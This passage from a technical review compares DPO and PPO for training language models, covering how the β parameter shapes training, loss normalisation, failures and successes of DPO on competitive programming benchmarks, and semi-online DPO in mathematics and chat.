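If β is 2τ or less, the derivative starts at or below the tolerance and the policy stays at the reference model. Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. With τ = 0.0006, close to Kruzhilov's estimate, Δ would be 0 at β = 0.001, about 424 at 0.002, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. These are idealised upper limits, and the measured margins stayed below them. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same sweep, so the position of the peak isn't an independent test of the model, but the measured margins do rise and fall roughly as predicted.

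β affects training speed much less with AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use. AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels any factor that all gradients share. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, matters. Kruzhilov estimates that this constant halved the updates at the start of training when β was about 0.00001 in one set-up and 0.0000007 in another. For the usual values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, AdamW should remove almost all of the effect on speed. Differences in results across these values with AdamW therefore reflect β's role in the preference model more than its effect on training speed.

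### Why the loss can't be used to choose β

The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so two different policies can have the same loss. If β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, the loss is 0.313. It is also 0.313 if β = 0.02 and Δ = 50, although the second policy has changed the log-odds only half as much.

Kruzhilov produced such a case on UltraFeedback by using SGD and halving the learning rate when β doubled. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, which gave almost no basis for choosing between them. Yet their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points. The same setup on HelpSteer3 gave a roughly tenfold difference in KL divergence.

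Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}\right)$$

Dividing the DPO loss by β leaves the optimum unchanged for any positive β, but the slope of the loss with respect to Δ then starts at one half in size, whatever β is. Here Δ is the gap between the log-probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured against the reference model. As β approaches 0, the divided loss becomes −Δ/2, ignoring a term that doesn't depend on Δ, so it rewards a larger gap without limit. Runs at β = 0 were less stable than runs with a positive β.

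The new loss isn't meant to produce better models. When Kruzhilov adjusted the learning rate to compensate for the missing factor, the two losses gave closely matching results, and eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference in downstream scores. Eight pairs may have been too few to detect a small difference. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the experiments included no RLHF runs.

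### How much do scores change?

Xu and colleagues varied β for both DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF and APPS, using the same measures as in their other tests. They also ran PPO with β = 0, which removes the KL penalty. DPO can't train at that value because its loss is constant, so the gradient is zero.

| Task | Method | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
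| HH-RLHF | DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| APPS | PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| APPS | DPO | – | 12.56% | 12.0% | 12.32% |

DPO was no more sensitive to β than PPO in this range. On HH-RLHF, PPO lost nearly half of its gain over the SFT model when β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, while DPO lost less than a fifth. On APPS, DPO's three scores span 0.56 points. The paper elsewhere reports 12.8 per cent for DPO with the SFT model as its reference, apparently with the default β of 0.1, so the differences between β values may be noise.

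A poor choice of β also doesn't explain PPO's lead on HH-RLHF, at least among these values, because PPO's worst score (0.629) is higher than DPO's best (0.611).

PPO still beat DPO without the KL penalty (β = 0), which is harder to reconcile with the view that the penalty is what protects PPO. On HH-RLHF, it scored only 0.013 lower than with the default β and well above DPO. On APPS, it scored 2.1 points lower and slightly above DPO. PPO has other restraints, including its clipped updates and the team's practice of keeping the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Using a reward model as judge may also have missed some of the damage from drifting too far from the reference model.

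However, the same β doesn't restrain the two methods equally, and doubling it doesn't have the same effect on both, because its effect in PPO also depends on the scale of the reward. The team also gradually moved PPO's reference model towards the policy during training, which weakens the penalty.

Outside this fourfold range, β can greatly affect DPO's performance. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate collapsed at β = 0.005 and fell further with more epochs. So the lowest safe β depends on how long training lasts.

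Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied this kind of decline more broadly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Over-optimisation occurs when further training improves the reward a method optimises but true quality falls. In RLHF, it happens when the policy exploits errors in the reward model. They found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality declined across a wide range of KL budgets (allowed distances from the reference model), often before training completed one epoch. A higher β can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but a developer still needs to check the quality of generated responses during training.

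The best value also differs between set-ups. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, tested a variant of DPO that trains on only the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest "alignment scores". The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and the reference model 10 billion. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, was 18.6 per cent at β = 0.001, 22.5 per cent at 0.01 and 17.9 per cent at 0.1, which is the usual default and was the worst of the five values tested. These results may not carry over to ordinary DPO, where the reference model is normally the policy's own starting point.

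### Does a small change in β cause abrupt changes?

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports that a model's abilities can change sharply within a narrow range of β. He trained Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Each run had 200 steps, with four pairs per step. He scored each model by comparing the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to 14 short test questions, three of which tested logic. A positive score means that the model favours the correct answers.

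Mistral's average logic score was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at all the other values tested, including 0.009. Pollanen interprets this as a phase transition, by analogy with physics. The other two models' logic scores showed no such change. Qwen's scores changed smoothly, and Llama's logic score stayed negative.

The evidence for a transition is weak. Five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in their random seed had logic scores with a standard deviation of about 0.13 (a variance of 0.016). The supposed jump in the score between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009 was 0.22. If runs at those values vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a jump of this size could easily be chance. Pollanen also warns that the sign can change with the seed.

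The average also hides large differences between the three questions. At β = 0.01, their scores were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, which average just above zero. Accuracy on GSM8K was highest at β = 0.02, outside the range where the logic score was positive. The logic score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model reasons in general.

Pollanen also tested whether training at a higher β does lasting damage. He trained one group of Mistral models for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first group and −0.12 for the second (paired t-test, p = 0.032). But the second group had twice as much training, which could by itself have caused the lower score. A third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have separated the two explanations.

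More usefully for developers choosing β, he found that across the 13 values, Llama's logic score tended to be lower when the margin between preferred and rejected responses was larger at the end of training (a correlation of −0.91). For Mistral the correlation was +0.27. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities.

### Does a higher β mean stronger training?

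Papers disagree about the effect of raising β. In the original DPO derivation, a higher β holds the policy closer to the reference model. Pollanen treats a higher β as more "alignment pressure", although he also suggests that the pull towards the reference model may dominate at high values. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the original account, describing a higher β as producing stronger updates and a lower one as keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

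Each description is true of a different stage of training. The table shows the size of the derivative for a single pair, which measures how strongly its label influences Δ.

| Current Δ | Pull at β = 0.03 | Pull at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.019 | 0.299 |
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.0007 |

At first, the higher β produces a gradient ten times as large. The two gradients are almost equal by Δ = 10, and by Δ = 20 the higher β has nearly stopped changing the model while the lower one continues to. A higher β therefore changes the model faster at first but less in total, if training lasts long enough for the lower β to overtake it. To compare two papers, a reader needs the formula and the values of β, not the words "strong" and "weak".

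*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that the best β depends on the data. A low β worked better when the two responses in each pair were close in quality, but it led to overfitting when the gap was wide, so a higher β worked better there. Their method adjusts β for each batch according to the current gap in implicit reward between the paired responses.

He and colleagues also give wide-gap pairs a higher β, but for the opposite reason, since they want those pairs to influence the policy more. Before training, three language models rate how large the difference between two responses is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings sets β for the pair:

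$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27 \times \text{size of gap} \times \text{confidence}$$

A clear factual error might get ratings of 0.8 and 0.9, so β would be 0.22. A doubtful difference in style with ratings of 0.2 and 0.5 would get a β of 0.06. AdamW doesn't cancel these differences in β, because the factor now varies from pair to pair.

The table of pulls suggests that this works differently from how He and colleagues describe it. Clear errors have more influence early on, but doubtful pairs keep pulling for longer and can end with larger changes if training continues. The method's best feature may be its protection against wrong labels, since at Δ = −20, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label, a pair with β = 0.03 pulls about 15 times less than one with β = 0.3.

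He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared their method with DPO at the best of three fixed values of β (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and with a random β for each pair. The table shows length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. The default schedule combines all three raters and three versions of the rating prompt.

| Model | Before DPO | Random β | Best fixed β | Default schedule | Best schedule |
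|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The best schedule beat the best fixed β on two of the four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. But the team used scores on the same benchmark to choose that schedule from many combinations of rater and prompt, while they made only three attempts with fixed-β DPO. The default schedule is a fairer test, and it scored slightly lower than the best fixed β on all three models for which the team reported it.

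The default schedule beat random values of β by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings may contain useful information. But the two schedules might also differ in their average β, which would be enough to change the scores. The default schedule also needs nine ratings per pair, about 540,000 in total, whereas finding the best fixed β took three training runs for each model.

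## Why did DPO fail at competitive programming?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that DPO made their models worse at competitive programming, and in one case left a model unable to solve any problems, while PPO improved the larger models. DPO's failure is surprising because the labels contain few mistakes and don't depend on anyone's taste. Each problem asks for a complete program that gives the right output in every test, and a computer can run the tests.

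### How tests replaced human preferences

The team trained three sizes of Code Llama on two public collections of problems. APPS has 10,000 problems at three levels (introductory, interview and competition), half for training and half for testing. CodeContests, which DeepMind released in 2022, is harder.

PPO again received 10 points for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other, so a program that failed one test out of twenty scored the same as one that didn't run.

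DPO needs preference pairs, which APPS doesn't supply, so the team used iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and tests showed which were correct. Each pair combined a correct program with an incorrect one. For many problems all five programs failed, so the team used a correct solution from APPS as the preferred program. CodeContests includes both correct and incorrect programs, so the team could also run ordinary DPO on pairs from that dataset.

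The table shows pass@5 percentages on the APPS test problems. The last column weights the interview level three times as heavily as each of the other two levels, as in the earlier test with different reference models.

| Model size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 7 billion | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
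| 7 billion | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| 13 billion | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| 13 billion | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| 13 billion | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| 34 billion | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 34 billion | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| 34 billion | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

Iterative DPO scored below SFT at every model size and difficulty level. PPO more than doubled the largest model's score on competition problems, but it scored slightly below SFT at 7 billion parameters.

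On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem. The team ran them on the public tests in the problem description and submitted only ten to the hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved this way.

| Method | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5 | 3.2 |
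| PPO | 19.7 | 22.4 |

After one epoch of ordinary DPO, the model produced many meaningless snippets of code. PPO scored 22.4 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent for AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier 41-billion-parameter system.

### How fair was the comparison?

PPO and iterative DPO both learned from real test results on APPS, so neither had better feedback about whether a program was correct. The experiment therefore didn't test two-stage RLHF, in which PPO would have to rely on a learned reward model, and such models make mistakes on code. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained PPO on programming with a learned reward model and discarded the samples whose rewards seemed unreliable. They report gains of 7.9 per cent on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 10.0 per cent on a harder set of contest problems.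 PPO can therefore work on code with a learned reward, but if discarding samples helps that much, errors in the reward must reduce performance considerably.

The ordinary DPO run on CodeContests also differed from PPO in that it trained on programs from the dataset rather than programs the model generated. This difference could explain some of the collapse, since the same team saw a similar collapse on APPS when they used a pretrained model as DPO's reference.

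Iterative DPO was meant to avoid this mismatch but only partly did. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 14.6 per cent of the APPS test problems within five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard for it, all five of its programs would have failed on roughly 85 per cent of them. In most pairs, the preferred program would then have been a correct one from the dataset, and the rejected program an incorrect one from the model. DPO can lower its loss on such pairs by learning to distinguish the styles of the two sources, without learning much about correctness.

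PPO also ran for 16 epochs to DPO's one, with a learning rate ten times as high. Running DPO for longer on the same pairs wouldn't have helped, since it was already making the models worse. But PPO used far more test results. If the model generated one program per problem in each epoch, PPO used 80,000 programs on APPS, compared with 25,000 in a round of iterative DPO.

With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of a difference between overall APPS scores is about 0.7 points. PPO's lead over SFT at 34 billion parameters is nearly ten times that. At 13 billion, iterative DPO scored 0.7 points below SFT, which could be chance, especially as another DPO run in the paper scored 12.8 per cent, level with SFT. The evidence that DPO does serious harm is therefore strongest for the 7-billion-parameter model on APPS and for CodeContests. The results come from one family of models and one way of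 building pairs, so they don't show that DPO must fail on programming.

### PPO also failed at first

PPO's success depended on careful tuning. The team started with a basic version with a batch size of 64, then added three techniques one at a time. The table shows the effect on the 34-billion-parameter model's APPS scores.

| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
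| SFT, before PPO | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| With advantage normalisation | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With large batches as well | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 18.7 |
| With a moving reference as well | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.5 |

Basic PPO hurt performance much more than iterative DPO, which scored 13.2 overall. A team that tried no other version of PPO would have concluded that DPO was better for code. But in dialogue, basic PPO already scored close to PPO's best.

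**Advantage normalisation** keeps the size of the learning signal similar from batch to batch. The training code subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage, then divides by the standard deviation. For simplicity, suppose the advantage is the reward minus the batch average. If half the programs in a batch pass, every advantage is 5 or −5. If only one of 64 passes, its advantage is 9.8 and the others each have −0.16. The standard deviation is 5 in the first batch and 1.2 in the second. Normalisation makes it 1 in both, so easy problems no longer dominate the updates. The passing program in the second batch then has an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1 for each passing program in the first.

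Large batches make it more likely that each update includes a correct program. If 1 per cent of the model's programs pass, a batch of 64 has about a 53 per cent chance of containing none. With 512, the final batch size, the chance is below 1 per cent. When a batch contains no correct program, the model has no working example to learn from, but normalisation can still turn small random differences within the batch into a large update.

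A moving reference is a running average of the policy's recent weights, so it slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty therefore discourages sudden changes more than gradual movement away from the SFT model. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference holds the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But PPO with a moving reference no longer optimises the fixed objective from which DPO was derived, so some of PPO's lead over DPO comes from the change of objective.

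The team added the techniques in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each would achieve alone. Normalisation brought PPO only 0.8 points above SFT, and most of the final gain came when the team added the other two.

On CodeContests, basic PPO raised pass@10 from the SFT model's 0.9 per cent to 4.3 per cent but lowered pass@1,000 from 12.0 to 7.7 per cent. It found correct programs in fewer attempts, but for fewer problems. The full version of PPO raised both scores, to 6.8 and 21.4 per cent. It therefore solved some problems that the SFT model had failed to solve in 1,000 attempts, as well as producing the SFT model's existing solutions more often.

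### What makes code difficult for DPO?

**A few tokens can decide whether a program works.** *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, that began and ended with the same code. The researchers gave a model the shared beginning plus the middle of one of the two programs, then let it write the rest 20 times. It produced a correct program 90 per cent of the time after the correct middle, and 3 per cent after the incorrect one. The researchers had selected the pairs for this contrast, so the figures don't describe typical programs.

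The paper's criticism that DPO treats all parts of a program equally isn't quite true of these pairs. The shared beginning has the same probability in both programs, so its two log-ratios cancel in the DPO loss. The log-ratios for the shared ending don't cancel, because the ending follows different code in each program. Suppose two programs differ only in where a loop stops, and both end by returning the total. DPO trains the model to make that last line more likely after the correct loop and less likely after the incorrect one. Making it less likely after the incorrect loop is useless, because the mistake is in the loop.

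Training on pairs of similar responses also risks likelihood displacement, where the preferred response becomes less probable. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, using APPS problems and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. During DPO, the probability of both the correct and the incorrect programs fell, even when the model had first been trained with SFT on the correct ones.

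A preference label covers the whole program, so it doesn't show which line was wrong. That alone can't explain why PPO did better, because PPO's reward was also a single number for each program. PPO's value function helps a little. With the settings that Xu and colleagues used, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value function's prediction at that point. If the predicted reward for a failing program falls from 6 to 0.3 at a bug, the tokens up to the bug get a penalty of about 6 and the later ones only 0.3.

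GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has no value function, and *Ockhamareto* (2026) points out that the standard version gives every token in a response the same advantage. Reinforcement learning therefore shares DPO's difficulty in identifying which part of a program is wrong. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) tries to locate errors by comparing a program's execution with that of a known correct solution. Reinforcement learning can also average out the problem over many programs, because the rewards and penalties for a harmless line tend to cancel if it appears in both passing and failing attempts.

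A program gets the same test result every time, so the correct program in a pair is always labelled as preferred, and DPO has no finite target for the margin between the two. PPO's target is finite but also very large. With a reward of 10 and β = 0.1, its exact solution multiplies the odds of a correct program against an incorrect one by e¹⁰⁰. But PPO's reward doesn't favour meaningless snippets, because they fail the tests too, whereas the DPO loss doesn't control where the probability taken from the incorrect program goes, so some of it may go to such snippets.

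The KL penalty does little to stop PPO from moving towards correct programs. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's programs is correct, a policy that writes only those has a KL divergence of about 6.9 from the reference model. The penalty is then 0.69, while the reward is 10.

Correct programs are rare. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, five attempts have about a 5 per cent chance of including a success. Sixteen attempts, one in each of PPO's epochs, have about a 15 per cent chance, and the odds improve if the model learns from other problems between attempts. Ordinary DPO trains only on its existing pairs, and iterative DPO generates new programs only between rounds.

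This fits PPO's success with the largest model but not the difference between the two smaller ones. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model solved 11.2 per cent of problems and gained nothing from PPO. The 13-billion-parameter model started only slightly higher, at 12.7 per cent, and gained 2.4 points.

Training on fixed data doesn't always fail. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to programs collected in advance, comparing each program's reward with the average reward of the other programs for the same problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition-level problems, this raised pass@1 by 88 per cent and pass@10 by 40 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered both. Percentage gains can look large when the starting score is low, but these scores did rise, whereas Xu and colleagues saw scores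 fall with DPO.

A 0.5-billion-parameter model improved only when the weights on its training programs ranged from 0.37 to 2.72 instead of from −1 to 1. The paper attributes the improvement to the scale of the reward. Another possible reason is that all the weights became positive, so training no longer lowered the probability of any program.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) reports training on CodeNet, a collection of programs with recorded test results. It suggests that human-written code may resemble what a language model would write, because the pretraining data included so much human-written code. If so, unfamiliar programs are a less likely cause of DPO's collapse on CodeContests, and the DPO loss is a more likely one. A direct test would train the same starting model on the same programs, once with DPO and once with offline reinforcement learning.

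### When DPO improved code models

Later papers report better results with DPO, mostly on easier problems. In *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 write 15 programs and a set of tests for each task. Some of these tests were wrong, so the team scored programs and tests together, giving a program more credit for passing high-scoring tests and a test more credit when high-scoring programs passed it. After ten rounds of scoring, they paired high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones and fast programs with slow ones, for a total of 114,000 pairs.

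CodeDPO's main example starts from a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. SFT raised the model's HumanEval score from 47.6 to 73.2 per cent, and CodeDPO then raised it to 83.5 per cent. The CodeDPO loss included an SFT term on the preferred programs, which is one of the remedies for likelihood displacement.

Because of that term and the stronger model's programs, some of the gain could come from simple imitation. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team compared CodeDPO with SFT on the preferred programs alone. CodeDPO raised the HumanEval score from 31.5 to 42.1 per cent, and SFT raised it to 39.0, so imitation alone achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement. Training on randomly chosen pairs lowered the score to 21.3, so the labels mattered too.

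The Focused-DPO paper, by many of the same researchers, tested standard DPO on two of the same models. This time each model wrote its own programs, and the training set had 5,000 pairs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition-level problems.

| Starting model | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, pretrained | None | 39.9 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
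| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, pretrained | DPO, 5,000 own pairs | 41.2 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, pretrained | CodeDPO | 51.9 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| MagiCoder 6.7B, after SFT | None | 48.1 | 10.7 | 0.1 |
| MagiCoder 6.7B, after SFT | DPO, 5,000 own pairs | 49.1 | 10.9 | 0.4 |
| MagiCoder 6.7B, after SFT | CodeDPO | 53.1 | 16.3 | 0.7 |

DPO on the models' own programs made little difference. CodeDPO did much better on easy and medium problems, but it used over 20 times as many preference pairs, took its programs from another model and added an SFT term. The table doesn't show how much each of these helped, but none of them is part of the DPO loss. Even with CodeDPO, the models solved fewer than 1 per cent of the hard problems.

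Focused-DPO changes the loss so that the decisive middle part counts double and the ending of the rejected program doesn't count. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, this raised the LiveCodeBench average from 31.2 to 33.9 per cent, while standard DPO left it almost unchanged at 31.0. On HumanEval+, which adds stricter tests to HumanEval, standard DPO scored 85.4 per cent and Focused-DPO 87.8, a difference of four problems out of 164. Without the double weight, the Focused-DPO model solved one fewer problem. Giving the middle part five times the normal weight lowered its HumanEval+ score to 76.8 per cent.

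**Pairs from the model's own tests.** Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, avoided outside help altogether. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct wrote both the programs and the tests. The method works in three steps:

1. It prefers the program that passes the most tests, together with the hardest test that this program passes.
2. It rejects a program that fails an easy test, together with that test.
3. It joins each program to its test, so the preferred text contains a program that really does pass the test beside it, even if the test is wrong.

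Such pairs proved unreliable when checked with a larger model's tests. The preferred program passed and the rejected one failed in only 26 per cent of pairs chosen by a simpler method, and in 37 per cent of those chosen by DSTC. Judging by the paper's other figures, both programs were wrong in about 46 per cent of DSTC's pairs, and the order was reversed in about 2 per cent. Most pairs therefore gave little information about correctness, though few were reversed.

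The starting model averaged 47.5 per cent across eight scores from several programming benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 47.8 with the simpler pairs and to 49.2 with DSTC, which improved all eight scores. On a 33-billion-parameter model, DSTC improved seven of the eight. These gains are small, but the models had already gone through SFT, and none of the training programs came from a stronger model.

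Yin and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their 3,868 preference pairs came from human solutions and programs written by three larger models, and they tested on 500 APPS problems. The table shows pass@5 in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
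| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| MagiCoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

DPO improved five of the six models, so it doesn't always damage programming ability. But SFT did better every time, by 3 points on average. Adding DPO after SFT lowered the average by 1 point and helped none of the models. Iterative DPO similarly failed to improve on SFT in the 2024 experiments.

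Yin and colleagues argue that SFT is enough when tests can identify an ideal answer, because SFT raises the probability of that answer directly, while DPO may move probability to other answers. This explains results on problems in the training data better than results on new problems. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so a program that gains probability may also be correct.

The researchers expect DPO to help more with qualities such as speed, where a better program than the preferred one may exist. In five of the six models, adding DPO after SFT increased the share of programs that were more efficient than the dataset's solution, among those that passed all the tests. But some models wrote fewer correct programs. The share of problems with at least one program that was correct and more efficient averaged 12.5 per cent with DPO after SFT and 12.8 per cent with SFT alone.

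### DPO and reinforcement learning in current code training

Both kinds of training remain in use for code. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference optimisation as a standard technique for code models after pretraining. It lists several methods that, like Focused-DPO, apply preferences to parts of a program instead of the whole. The Focused-DPO paper says that the training of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a widely used model, included SFT and DPO on millions of examples.

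Reinforcement learning now often takes its reward directly from the tests, as PPO did in 2024. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) says the usual approach is to reward programs that pass the correctness tests. GRPO is a common algorithm, and *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model, used it. The paper uses GRPO rather than DPO because its reward is a program's speed on a real machine, measured during training, and DPO cannot use new measurements as they arrive.

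These are researchers' descriptions of the field, so they don't establish what the leading developers do or how much each method contributes to their models. The CodeDPO and Focused-DPO papers both claim that their methods can match online reinforcement learning with fewer resources, but acknowledge that they did not thoroughly compare their methods with it.

Reinforcement learning still depends on what the tests measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports that training for correctness hasn't made code models reliably fast, even in competitive programming, where testing is easy and there are many human solutions for comparison. Rewarding speed introduces other errors, because timings vary between runs and a program that is fast but wrong can pass a weak set of tests.

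## Does DPO catch up when it trains on its own fresh responses?

The DPO loss works with preference pairs from any source, so a developer can keep the loss and replace the fixed dataset with responses that the policy has just written. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe a range of such methods that differ in a single number, s. Training works as follows:

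1. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the responses. In mathematics, a verifier compares each final answer with the known one.
3. The training code pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, or a correct solution with an incorrect one.
4. The DPO loss updates the policy on these pairs.
5. After every s updates, the generator receives the policy's current weights.

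In online DPO, s is 1, so the current policy writes every response. In offline DPO, s is infinite, so the generator is always the starting model, however much the policy changes. Semi-online DPO uses values in between. Iterative DPO is a form of semi-online DPO that usually updates the generator only after a full pass through the prompts. Researchers call responses on-policy if the current policy or a recent version of it wrote them, and off-policy otherwise.

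Step 2 brings back the reward model that DPO was meant to remove. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO between DPO and PPO in complexity, because it needs a reward model but no value function. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that frequent calls to a judge during training can add a lot of overhead, and instead mixes existing data with a batch of on-policy pairs generated in advance. Semi-online DPO saves time by keeping the generator the same for s updates, so it can generate all the responses for those updates in parallel.

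Fresh responses can correct the error in an earlier example, where a policy had drifted to probabilities of 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90 for y₁, y₂ and y₃. DPO left it there because the dataset never compared y₃ with anything. If the policy generates its own pairs, about 98 per cent of the pairs with two different responses include y₃. The policy's implicit rewards give y₃ a 98 per cent chance of beating y₁. If a reward model scores y₁ at 0.693 and y₃ at 0, the chance under its scores is 33 per cent, so training lowers y₃'s probability. But if the reward model wrongly scores y₃ at 4, that chance is 96 per cent, and the policy hardly changes. Online DPO therefore depends on the reward model's accuracy, just as RLHF does.

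### Mathematics and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on two tasks. For mathematics, they used problems with known answers from NuminaMath, a large public collection. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and judged the responses with a reward model, Athene-RM-8B. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 judged by GPT-4, and scores on Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o.

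| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

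Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO on most of these measures. The responses in its pairs came from the starting model, so training on other models' responses can't explain the gap. The pairs matched the policy at first, but became outdated as training changed the policy.

Refreshing the generator every 100 updates was enough for DPO to catch up in mathematics, but it made training too unstable in chat. When the generator was refreshed every 10 updates in chat, DPO nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it closed only 4.8 points of the 12.2-point gap between offline and online DPO. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on AlpacaEval but lower on Arena-Hard.

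The chat scores also overstate how much the model improved. With GPT-4o as judge, the model trained with online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, far above the 43.5 of Meta's 70-billion-parameter version. But the reward model gave long answers higher scores, so responses grew longer during training, and the team had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. The same training lowered the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and maths together avoided that drop, with scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

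Offline DPO may have done worse in chat partly because its training data repeated. Training ran for 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so each of the 1,000 prompts came up about 48 times. If offline DPO's pairs were generated only once, it trained on the same pairs each time, while online DPO trained on new ones.

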